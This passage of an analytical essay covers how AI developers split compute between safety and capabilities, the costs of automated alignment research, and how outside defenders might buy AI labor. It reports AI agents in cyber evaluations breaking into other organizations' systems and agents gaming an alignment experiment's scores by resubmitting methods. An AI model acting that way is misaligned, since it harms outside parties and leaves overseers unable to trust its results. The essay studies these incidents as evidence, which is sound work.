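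OpenAI could interpret the pledge in several ways. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. OpenAI later described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety in general, which would let the company count work by other teams.

The pledge was also for 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so even if OpenAI had kept it, the pledged compute would have become a smaller share of the total. If the company's total compute tripled every year, the pledged amount would be about 7 percent of it after one year, 2 percent after two, and less than 1 percent after three. A pledge meant for the critical period would have to be a share of the compute the company has at that time.

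OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. Kahn's sources said that senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests. We would expect this from the pricing argument, since a manager who expects more from another project will refuse to lend the chips. Old hardware also fits the argument, because it is the least useful to other projects.

But internal politics also mattered. Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the team, voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. All the sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, the team's other leader, wrote publicly after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." This happened before AI did much AI research, so safety can lose out even without a large research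 feedback loop.

An agreement between companies could remove the competitive reason for devoting so little compute to safety. If two equal rivals each moved 10 percent of their chips to safety, neither would fall behind. Rob Wiblin suggested a contract under which companies would each devote, say, half of their compute to safety. Cotra replied that such a contract would probably run into antitrust law, though she thought government coordination was possible.

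A legal minimum would require a definition of safety research, which is hard to write because some work, such as stopping a model from lying to customers, makes the model both safer and easier to sell. Cotra imagines auditors asking every team leader what the team is working on, but doubts that regulators currently have the technical expertise to judge the answers.

### Where the compute goes

The best available figures separate research and training from serving customers, but they don't separate safety from capabilities.

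| Developer and year | Research, development and training | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 69% | 31% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% |
| A leading developer, 2026 (Dylan Patel's estimate) | 60% | 40% |
| A leading developer, 2027 (AI 2027's forecast) | about 80% | about 20% |

The 2024 percentages come from spending reports that Epoch AI collected. They are approximate because the $1 billion for research covers compute whose cost OpenAI spreads over several years. The last row comes from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In that forecast, experiments take 35 percent of compute, synthetic training data 20 percent, training runs 20 percent, customers 20 percent, and the AI researchers themselves only 5 to 10 percent. These shares add up to about 100 percent, so any safety work must be included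 in them.

OpenAI's research share fell between 2024 and 2025, whereas the forecast and Patel's argument predict that it will rise in later years. One explanation is that customer demand grew faster than the value of research. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, while its revenue rose from $1.16 billion to $16.3 billion. Anthropic therefore earned about $1.80 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, up from 50 cents. These figures average over all of its chips, including those used for research, but they suggest that safety teams now face much stronger competition for chips from the business of serving customers.

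The only figure for safety is the reported 1 to 2 percent, which covers one team at one company in 2023 and 2024. Even a share that small can buy a lot of AI labor when budgets grow quickly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Two percent of that would be $1 billion, almost as much as 20 percent of OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024. But safety work has to keep up with the results of other research, and research budgets are growing too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

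Safety teams' share of compute also understates the resources they receive. An alignment researcher who studies a new model benefits from the whole training run that produced it, even though the company counts that run as capabilities work. For the same reason, a safety team could make good use of a small budget as long as it had access to the best models.

A company could probably spare a few percent of its research and development compute without cutting into the final training run for its next model. Epoch AI finds that final training runs use a small part of this compute at both OpenAI and the Chinese developer MiniMax. At MiniMax, the share was about 12 percent, excluding video models. Managers can shrink or postpone the least promising experiments, which determine the marginal return on compute. However, a company that expects experiments to be its main bottleneck will be reluctant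 to give up even these.

### Whether safety pays for itself

Companies have selfish reasons to do safety work. An agent that might delete data, leak secrets or attack other computers needs constant supervision, which makes its labor less useful. Cotra describes a choice between checking everything, which slows the company down, and handing power to AI systems that might misuse it. Better alignment and monitoring would let a company use more AI labor, including in capabilities research.

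Suppose a developer has 100 units of AI labor and loses 30 percent of the output to checking and correcting mistakes, which leaves 70 units of useful work. It then moves 5 units to safety research, which cuts the loss to 15 percent. The remaining 95 units produce about 81 units of useful work, 11 more than before. If moving another 5 units cuts the loss only to 12 percent, useful work falls to about 79. The developer has no selfish reason to move those 5 units, even if doing so would halve the risk of a disaster for everyone else.

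A company can also save resources by checking less. This works well for the company until something goes wrong, and some failures may never be traced back to the company.

The incidents of 2026 tested this argument. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks and announced new security protocols. Axios described the pause more narrowly, as covering reinforcement learning to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models after agents probed US government sites, and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

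Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted at the end of August, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

The pauses support the idea that developers lose something when their agents are unsafe. OpenAI's pause in August lasted two weeks, so OpenAI lost at most about 3.8 percent of its annual research compute. If it spends $50 billion a year on compute and half goes to research, that is about $1 billion. Had all of its research compute stood idle, it would have been worth spending up to that much on safety to prevent the pause.

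The actual loss of compute was probably much smaller, because OpenAI stopped only certain kinds of training and could use the chips for other experiments or for customers. Delays to a new model or a second pause could increase the total loss. Still, counting only lost compute, avoiding one such pause a year would justify a safety share of a few percent at most, far below the 20 percent that OpenAI once promised.

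It is unclear how much of the compute and staff time freed by the pauses went to safety. Some of OpenAI's staff must have worked on the new security protocols, but the chips could have been used for many other things. A pause lowers the opportunity cost of defense only if it prevents the research that would otherwise take priority over defense, and stopping one kind of training still allows much of that research.

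The companies also acted only after the incidents, which suggests that they had underestimated the risk or decided to accept it. The failures were visible, involved other organizations and embarrassed the developers, so the companies had strong reasons to respond. They would have much less reason to spend money on a subtle flaw that might matter only in a much stronger model. Anthropic has also said little to suggest that it would slow down if others didn't. Mowshowitz reads its filing to mean that it will accept outside evaluators but won't slow down on its own.

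### What automated alignment research costs

If useful alignment research needs little compute, safety research could progress well even with a small share of a company's compute. Anthropic has run two experiments in which Claude models did alignment research largely by themselves.

The first, described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), concerned weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. This stands in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full potential. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 hours combined, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including model training.

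The success didn't fully carry over to other settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding. Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. The company cautions that it tested only one idea at that scale.

The second experiment, from August 2026, was much broader. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, flattery and obedience to harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared what they had learned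 before trying again.

The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one the method closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

For instance, a method that raises a model's score from 40 to 85 percent has closed 75 percent of the gap to 100 percent. The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model.

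Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. The methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, the trained models did better than the originals on almost every failure.

Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, though, because they could test and revise their methods while the people had one attempt. The agents' score was also the best of about 150, so luck inflated it somewhat. More tellingly, the agents did no better when they started from a human idea, which suggests that a shortage of human ideas wasn't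 holding them back on these problems.

Inference for each agent costs about $4 an hour at the price customers pay, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960. Training 150 small models for half an hour each takes 75 chip-hours, which adds $300 even at a high estimate of $4 per chip-hour. The evaluations cost extra, but a complete attempt at one alignment failure should still cost at most a few thousand dollars.

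At these prices, competition from capabilities research is unlikely to make this kind of alignment work unaffordable. The value of inference compute could rise 37-fold before an hour of an agent's work cost as much as an hour of a person's. A developer with a $50 billion compute budget could run a thousand such projects for a few million dollars.

The agents have also worked on a much larger model. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, taken before most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. Its best solution used only about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet optimized for the same audit that supplied the final score, and Anthropic's full training must address many problems besides these ten.

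These experiments were cheap partly because failures appeared within minutes. Chen and colleagues warn that more serious failures may appear only when agents work for days, and that progress on alignment could then fall behind progress on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. If each of the 150 methods needed a full day on 1,000 chips, the experiments would take 3.6 million chip-hours and cost about $8.5 million at the March rental price of an H100, while the agents' labor might still cost only thousands of dollars. Alignment research would then compete directly with capabilities research for the compute to run experiments.

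Some alignment problems also can't be scored reliably. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could fail even if no AI sabotages it. Important parts of alignment research are hard to define precisely and hard for people to supervise, so the work might look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. A company would then think it had solved the problem and release a dangerous model.

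More AI labor wouldn't necessarily fix this, because additional agents could repeat the same error. The problem also weakens the argument that safety work benefits the company that does it. A company that wants to use its agents freely needs to be confident in them, but mistaken confidence would let it use them just as freely until something goes wrong.

In the August experiment, a monitor found cheating in 2.4 percent of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, though they note that the agents made little effort to avoid detection. As research gets cheaper, checking that the results are real may make up a larger part of the cost of alignment.

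### When the cost of safety peaks

Owen Cotton-Barratt describes a safety tax, the amount a developer has to invest to stay safe at a given level of capability. Most technologies don't change how easily developers can make that investment. Better solar panels, for example, don't do much for research on solar panel safety. AI is different because it can do both safety research and the capabilities research that makes more safety research necessary.

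What matters is therefore how well AI does one kind of research compared with the other. Let r be the amount of safety research needed for each unit of capabilities research, and let k be how much safety research a chip does for each unit of capabilities research it could have done. The share of research chips that safety needs is:

safety's share = r ÷ (r + k)

Suppose each four units of capabilities research require one unit of safety research, so r is 0.25.

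| Safety research per chip, relative to capabilities research (k) | Share of research chips that safety needs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 56% |

If AI becomes five times as productive in capabilities research but no more productive in safety research, the share of AI labor that safety requires rises from 20 to 56 percent, no matter how cheap that labor has become.

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to be low for the first AI systems that match people in general ability. Such systems would struggle to gain independent power or run a secret AI laboratory, since both take a lot of resources. They might try to influence a company from within, but its staff could watch for this and would still control the hardware.

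He expects the tax to be highest when AI is mildly to moderately superhuman. These systems could do much more damage than earlier ones. Their abilities may also be very uneven, so they might speed up capabilities research much more than safety research. Before this stage, people do enough of the work that no field can progress much faster than the others. Much later, AI should be able to automate every kind of research well, so progress will depend mainly on where companies put their compute.

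Safety research could in principle advance faster, but Cotton-Barratt thinks capabilities research has the advantage. Developers can measure capabilities more easily, and safety research may require philosophical judgment that capabilities research doesn't. The August experiment fits this view, since the agents did well on alignment problems that had clear scores. It also suggests that better benchmarks could lower the tax by turning more of alignment into work that agents can test.

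Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to fall again as AI approaches strong superintelligence, because researchers will have worked out much of the general theory of how to build safe systems. That depends on AI becoming good at the more philosophical questions. If it stays much better at problems with clear right answers, the tax could stay high for longer. Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident about the timing, and a new approach to building AI might make the earlier safety methods obsolete.

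If he is right, safety will need its largest share of AI labor at about the time AI speeds up capabilities research the most. A company that had been giving safety 2 percent of its research chips would have to increase that share tenfold to reach even the 20 percent in the table's middle row, just when those chips were most valuable for staying ahead of its rivals.

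## Whether defenders outside the AI companies could buy AI labor

An AI company can put more AI labor into safety by moving chips from one team to another. A foundation, a government agency or the volunteers who maintain a piece of open-source software have to get it from someone else. During the critical period, developers might refuse to sell access to their best models, or they might sell it at a price that reflects what the same chips would be worth in research. Saving money in advance would help outside defenders pay a high price, but it wouldn't help if developers refused to sell.

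Outside defenders are also small customers. About 250 organizations spend $10 million or more a year with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. A foundation that spent $100 million a year would be among the larger ones. But it would supply only about 0.2 percent of the company's revenue, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts at a pace of about $46 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also has $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, so hardly any foundation could outbid it for chips it badly wanted for research.

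### Why developers may keep selling at first

Ajeya Cotra expects that outsiders who can afford frontier AI labor will be able to buy it when the critical period begins. She told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies seem to have little protection from competition and may be within a month of each other in capability. A company that withheld its best model would then lose customers to a rival with one nearly as good. Cotra notes that a few years earlier OpenAI had a much larger lead, and a monopoly seemed more plausible.

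An AI company with a large lead could keep its best models for its own research and release only models just good enough to beat its rivals' public ones. It would give up some profit, but a company that runs on investors' money might accept that if it expected to end up with far more powerful AI than anyone else. Investors who want quarterly earnings would resist, and the chief executive couldn't easily reassure them without revealing the models the company was holding back.

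Anthropic's plan to go public should add to that pressure, though perhaps not by much. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean the founders will largely control the company for as long as they stay.

The competition that keeps the best models on sale could also make them expensive for defenders. A developer with a rival one month behind has good reason to keep selling, but also to value every chip-hour of research.

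### Chip rents and usage limits in 2026

The 2026 market shows early signs of both problems. Steve Newman's *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) describes a compute shortage that arose even though the world's installed AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. Newman attributes the shortage to agents, since one request can keep an agent busy for hours, and a software engineer with several agents can use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year.

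Rents rose for old chips as well as new ones. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, compared rents with those of January 2026 using figures from the company Ornn Data. Rents were up 35 percent for Nvidia's H100, 120 percent for the newer B200 and 160 percent for the H200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Another data company, Silicon Data, found a much smaller rise for the B200, from just under $5 an hour in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 by August, according to the Russian article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). The Ornn figures are from a later date, which may explain part of the difference. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave an "implied" B200 price of $9.52, which is a different measure from the other two.

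The price a defender pays also depends on how it buys. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of actual H100 rentals, at $2.74 an hour, with a median advertised rate of $3.53. A charity that accepts the advertised rate would pay 29 percent more than the index. Buyers who rent by the hour also risk sudden price increases. Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (2026) reported that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 percent from October 1.

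Most defenders would buy tokens from a developer instead of renting chips, and the shortage affected token buyers mainly through limits on use. Newman reports that AI providers, especially Anthropic, tightened their limits or replaced flat fees with charges based on usage. He was paying $200 a month each to Anthropic and OpenAI, and expected to spend more the following year to keep up with the best models. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that even in November, subscribers to Anthropic's Pro plan could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable, its top public model.

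### The list price of the best model

Anthropic's best models got cheaper even as chips got more expensive. Anthropic sells its most capable model in two versions. Fable is open to the public and blocks most cybersecurity requests, while Mythos is for organizations the company has vetted. The table shows prices per million tokens.

| Models | Date | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | $25 | $125 |
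| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |

The April price comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the June price from teiss' *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*, and the last two from Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The price fell by 68 percent in seven months. Most of that drop came when Anthropic turned a restricted preview into a public product, so the 20 percent cut in November is the fairer comparison.

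Anthropic had room to cut prices. Tom's Hardware calculated that serving customers cost the company about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic says typical workloads cost about 25 percent less on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, partly because of a lower price and partly because the model gets more out of each token.

The fall in the best model's price is evidence against the pricing argument, at least for 2026, because the price should have risen if research were already pricing customers out. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic says in its filing that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. Anthropic limited customers' usage instead of raising prices, so a defender with a large, urgent project might be unable to buy enough AI labor at the list price.

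### Customer demand or internal research

Anthropic's accounts give some idea of how much of the scarcity comes from its own research. Its compute bill rose by $6.62 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and $1.36 billion of that increase went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's estimates imply that, after allowing for free users, 70 to 80 percent of the increase went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

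So Anthropic put most of its additional computing power into its own work while customers were waiting. That fits Dylan Patel's claim that developers will value research above sales. But the accounts don't separate AI labor from the training of new models, and some of the internal use isn't for research. The unmet demand may also be worth less than it seems. A subscriber on a flat fee who hits a usage limit would like more tokens but wouldn't necessarily pay $40 per million for them.

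Customer demand probably matters more than research in the wider rental market. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's research used only about 5 to 8 percent of the world's AI computing power, based on the company's share of the total and its roughly even split between research and customers. Andreessen Horowitz found that token use had risen sharply since the spring on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, though this covers only part of demand. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian article on the rental figures, points out that the figures don't show why rents rose, and that power shortages and the supply of data centers also affect rents.

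Defenders who rented chips in 2026 were therefore bidding mostly against other customers, but those who wanted more access to Claude than Anthropic would sell were also competing with Anthropic's researchers.

### Models withheld for safety reasons

Defenders met refusals in 2026, though not for the reason Cotra describes. In April, Anthropic announced that it wouldn't make Mythos Preview generally available because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, but the model passed risky cyber requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

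The US government then shut off even the restricted version with an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 12, Anthropic cut off its cyber defense partners, as the security news site Red Hot Cyber reported. The company later restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations with the government's approval. Money saved for AI labor would not have restored a defender's access during those weeks.

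In August, OpenAI also delayed a model, GPT-6 Astra, which had shown critical hacking abilities in safety tests. It offered vetted defenders a version of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that refused fewer cybersecurity requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been getting frequent refusals from frontier models. A request to find a way into a hospital's network looks much the same whether it comes from the hospital or from a criminal, so safeguards that stop the criminal also hinder the hospital.

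Price had little to do with these restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, and both cost $8 and $40 per million tokens, but Anthropic sells the cyber abilities only to vetted companies.

The restrictions give AI companies great influence over who gets to defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of power in the industry. Large firms with security departments can pass a vetting process more easily than a volunteer who maintains a widely used program. The restrictions matter much less for defensive work outside cybersecurity and biology, such as drafting a treaty, because the public version of the model is usually good enough.

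### Access without a bidding contest

The developers that restricted these models also gave some defenders access on generous terms. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7 with eleven partners, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview, and participants would pay the list price once those ran out. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to groups that work on open-source security.

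In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. In August it added a $35 million credit fund for open-source security, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In October it opened a verification program with three levels of access, and any security team can apply.

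The basic tier of OpenAI's Daybreak program, Daybreak Blue, gives verified defenders mainline models that refuse less often, and Daybreak Red gives approved organizations specialized cyber models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* reports 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces. The $1 billion is for defenders who can't afford the tools, including water utilities, community banks, local governments and open-source maintainers. OpenAI is providing it as credits, access and training rather than cash, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*.

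OpenAI had earlier offered states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits after attacks on US water systems. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, state and utility staff used the help to review code, develop patches and confirm that the fixes worked without interrupting water service.

The developers spend less than these sums, though they may give up more. At Anthropic's average serving cost, $100 million in credits would use about $15 million worth of compute. But Anthropic has more demand than it can serve. If it could have sold the same tokens to other customers, it gave up as much as $100 million in revenue. It gave up much less if the chips would otherwise have sat idle at night.

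Access to the best model isn't guaranteed either. OpenAI's table of access levels lists Astra among the models with standard safeguards, but not among those that refuse less often for Daybreak Blue users. OpenAI also doesn't promise applicants eligibility, funding or a particular model, according to its *Apply for Daybreak access credits*.

Some defenders can get the results of AI labor without access to the model. Since August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but can't ask Mythos to write an attack. This deals with the risk of misuse, so a developer could offer scans to far more people than it could vet. Customers pay only the normal rate for the tokens. However, the scans use just as many chips as direct access would, and they wouldn't make the work any cheaper if research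 drove up the value of compute.

The supply of AI labor may no longer be the main constraint on cyber defense. The first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and fixing them. AI can write many of the patches, but a person must approve each one in Anthropic's scanning product. A maintainer with 300 unread reports would gain more from a paid colleague than from another million dollars in AI credits.

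It is hard to know whether such programs would survive the critical period. Developers have reasons to help defenders even without payment, since a disaster caused by their models would bring lawsuits and regulation. Vetted defenders also become customers. But each program so far has been voluntary, and a credit pledge in dollars loses value as prices rise. At $40 per million output tokens, $100 million buys 2.5 trillion tokens, but it would buy only half a trillion if the price rose fivefold. Defenders would be safer with a pledge of a fixed number of tokens from the best available model.

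### Open-weight models as a fallback

A defender who can't buy frontier models can download an open-weight one and run it on rented chips. The defender doesn't need a developer's approval, and nobody can withdraw the model afterward. Alignment researchers can also retrain it or examine its weights and activations, which most developers don't allow with their best models.

The drawback of open-weight models is that they are behind the frontier. Many of the best come from Chinese companies, which people usually place three to six months behind. Newman thinks the real gap is about eight months, because these models do better on benchmarks than in use. That gap could matter a great deal when defenders are racing attackers to find new flaws, though it hardly matters for routine work that older models can do.

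Faster research would widen the gap. Suppose open-weight models are eight months behind and the leading developers start making three months' worth of ordinary progress every month. If the open-weight developers continue at the old pace, after half a year they will be behind by 20 months' worth of ordinary progress. Ordinarily, a model eight months behind is only slightly old, but most customers have stopped using one that is 20 months behind.

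Open-weight developers might keep up by training on the output of leading models, but only if the leaders sell access to them. Newman says Chinese companies appear to train partly on data that US models generate. If a leading developer kept its best model to itself, these companies couldn't copy it. Anthropic says its November models have its strongest protections yet against such copying, so the gap could grow even while frontier models stay on sale.

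Attackers can download the same open-weight models and remove any safeguards. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without protection against misuse. An open-weight release would therefore help attackers as soon as it helped defenders. Defenders benefit most if they have already used a restricted model to fix their software.

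Open-weight models protect a defender from a developer that refuses to sell, but only partly from high prices, because they don't lower the price of chips. If AI research drove chip rents up fivefold, running the same open-weight model for an hour would cost five times as much.

### Hedging against a high price

A foundation can prepare for expensive AI labor by owning assets that would gain value as its price rises. Cotra suggests buying shares in Nvidia and other companies that profit from AI or, in the extreme case, the chips themselves.

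Suppose AI labor becomes 5 times as expensive. A fund that holds only cash can buy 20 percent of what it could before. If the fund had put 40 percent of its money into assets that also rise fivefold, each original dollar would now be worth 0.60 + 0.40 × 5 = $2.60. Divided by the fivefold price, that buys 52 percent of the original amount. In general:

share of the original amount = (1 − h + h × a) ÷ p

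Here h is the share of the fund in these assets, a is the factor by which their value rises, and p is the factor by which AI labor gets more expensive.

| Price of AI labor | Value of the assets | Fund in cash buys | Fund with 40% in the assets buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 5 times | 20% | 52% |
| 5 times | 2 times | 20% | 28% |
| Half | Half | 200% | 160% |

The hedge loses money if AI labor gets cheaper, but the fund can then afford the loss. The larger risk is that the assets' value won't track the price of AI labor. Nvidia's shares fell 7.6 percent in the month Andreessen Horowitz published its figures on rising rents, because investors worried about heavy spending and debt in the industry. Shares in AI developers might be a better hedge, since the developers would collect the gains from faster research. But a foundation that held them would profit when developers race ahead, even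 if it wants them to be careful.

Hardware has held its value better. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 chip sold for about $8,565 in March 2025 and later for $16,000, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. A foundation that owns 1,000 chips can also use them itself, however high rents go. Cotra proposes renting such chips to businesses in ordinary times and taking them back for defensive work in the critical period. The contracts would have to be short so that the foundation could get its chips back when it needed them.

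A foundation that owned chips would still need access to the best models. Developers guard the files that contain their models, so Cotra expects that the foundation would have to make a deal with one. A developer short of computing power might welcome the deal, since it could run its newest model on the foundation's chips, under its own security, without taking any chips away from its research. The developer would probably also offer to rent the foundation's chips for research at a high price, but the foundation would control how they were used and could decline in order to keep them for defense.

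A foundation has to organize all this before the critical period. Cotra says that a grant at Coefficient Giving may pass through two to four layers of approval, and that a billion-dollar purchase of AI labor might need a different process. Even a well-hedged fund could lose several months of the critical period while its staff decided what to buy.

### Reserved capacity and public compute

A defender can also sign a contract now for chips later. By October 2026, a defender who had rented H100s on a one-year contract in March was paying about 14 percent less than the average renter. Larger firms sign such contracts on a scale that leaves fewer chips for everyone else. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade, and about 80 percent of that was non-cancellable or payable whether or not it used the chips, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's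 IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

Such terms are risky for a charity. If the critical period comes two years later than expected, the charity will have paid for chips it had little use for, unless the contract lets it rent them to others. Several foundations could share the commitment, which would also help them bargain for a lower rate. Chips alone would not give them access to a closed model, so they should negotiate for tokens as well.

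Governments could provide chips to defenders and researchers who can't pay. IFP, a think tank that promotes faster scientific progress, notes that AI-driven research needs more computing power than universities have.

A public pool of 10,000 H100s would provide about 88 million chip-hours a year, worth $240 million at October's rental price. That is a little over 1 percent of what Anthropic was spending on computing in 2026. The pool would be too small to train a frontier model, but it could run open-weight models for thousands of hospitals and local governments, and alignment researchers could use it for experiments they can't do through a developer's website.

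Unlike foundations, governments can also pass laws that put their own orders first, even when a developer would earn more by using the chips for research. The suspension in June was an early sign of their control over access. Within days of a model's release, the US government stopped American defenders from using it, and it later approved the organizations that could have it back. A government with that much control could also require a developer to keep serving the people who run power grids and water systems.

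## When to do defensive work, and what a slowdown changes

In the two-period example, a developer that cares only about defense does best to use its first 100 units of compute for research and leave all defensive work until later. That plan relies on having another 100 units to use before the danger arrives. If less time is left, or if the research brings the danger closer, the developer should start on defense much sooner.

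### How much time is left

Suppose only 25 units of compute remain before the deadline, perhaps because attackers will soon have a model that finds software flaws. If the developer spends R units on research now:

total defensive work = (100 − R) + 25 × (1 + 2 × √(R/100))

Research raises later efficiency as much as before, but only 25 units benefit. The developer should spend 6.25 units on research, for a total of 131.25. It would get 125 with no research, and 75 if it spent all of the first 100 units on research. The table compares this deadline with later ones.

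| Compute left before the deadline | Best research spending now | Total with the best plan | Total with no research | Total with all research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.25 | 131.25 | 125 | 75 |
| 50 | 25 | 175 | 150 | 150 |
| 100 | 100 | 300 | 200 | 300 |

When the remaining compute halves, the best amount to use for research falls to a quarter of what it was. The deadline also determines whether it is worse to skip research or to do nothing else. With 25 units left, a developer that skips research loses only 5 percent of the defensive work it could have done, while one that does only research loses 43 percent. With 100 units left, a developer that skips research loses a third.

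In practice nobody knows the deadline. If deadlines of 25 and 100 units are equally likely, the best compromise is to spend about 39 units on research, which gives an average total of about 202, compared with 187.5 from planning for either deadline alone. But the compromise yields only 117 units if the early deadline is the real one, so a developer that mainly fears being caught unprepared should spend less than 39 units on research.

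Research may also bring the danger closer. Suppose the developer again expects 100 units later, but each unit of research removes one of them:

total defensive work = (100 − R) + (100 − R) × (1 + 2 × √(R/100))

The developer now does best by spending about 11 units on research, which gives a total of about 237. The total is 200 with no research. It is zero if the developer spends all of the first 100 units on research, because the danger arrives before the developer has done any defensive work.

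This version fits a leading developer better than a small one, whose research has little effect on when dangerous models appear. It also assumes that the research makes AI better at everything. If the developer could use the same compute to make AI better only at defense, the danger would not come sooner, and the original total of 300 would be possible again. Ajeya Cotra similarly suggested to 80,000 Hours that AI skilled at AI research could spend part of the critical period improving its own weak areas, such as biodefense or moral philosophy.

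However, much research helps both sides. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) treats any general speedup of AI as a downside to weigh against the benefit of having a defensive tool earlier. It suggests this downside would be very small for something like a negotiation tool, but automating research in one field could help automate it in others.

### Whether cheaper AI labor is worth the wait

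A hospital or a foundation benefits from the developers' research without doing any itself, so it only has to decide whether to buy AI labor now or later. Its choice depends on three quantities:

gain from waiting = (growth in work per chip-hour ÷ growth in the price of a chip-hour) × share of the work's value left after the delay

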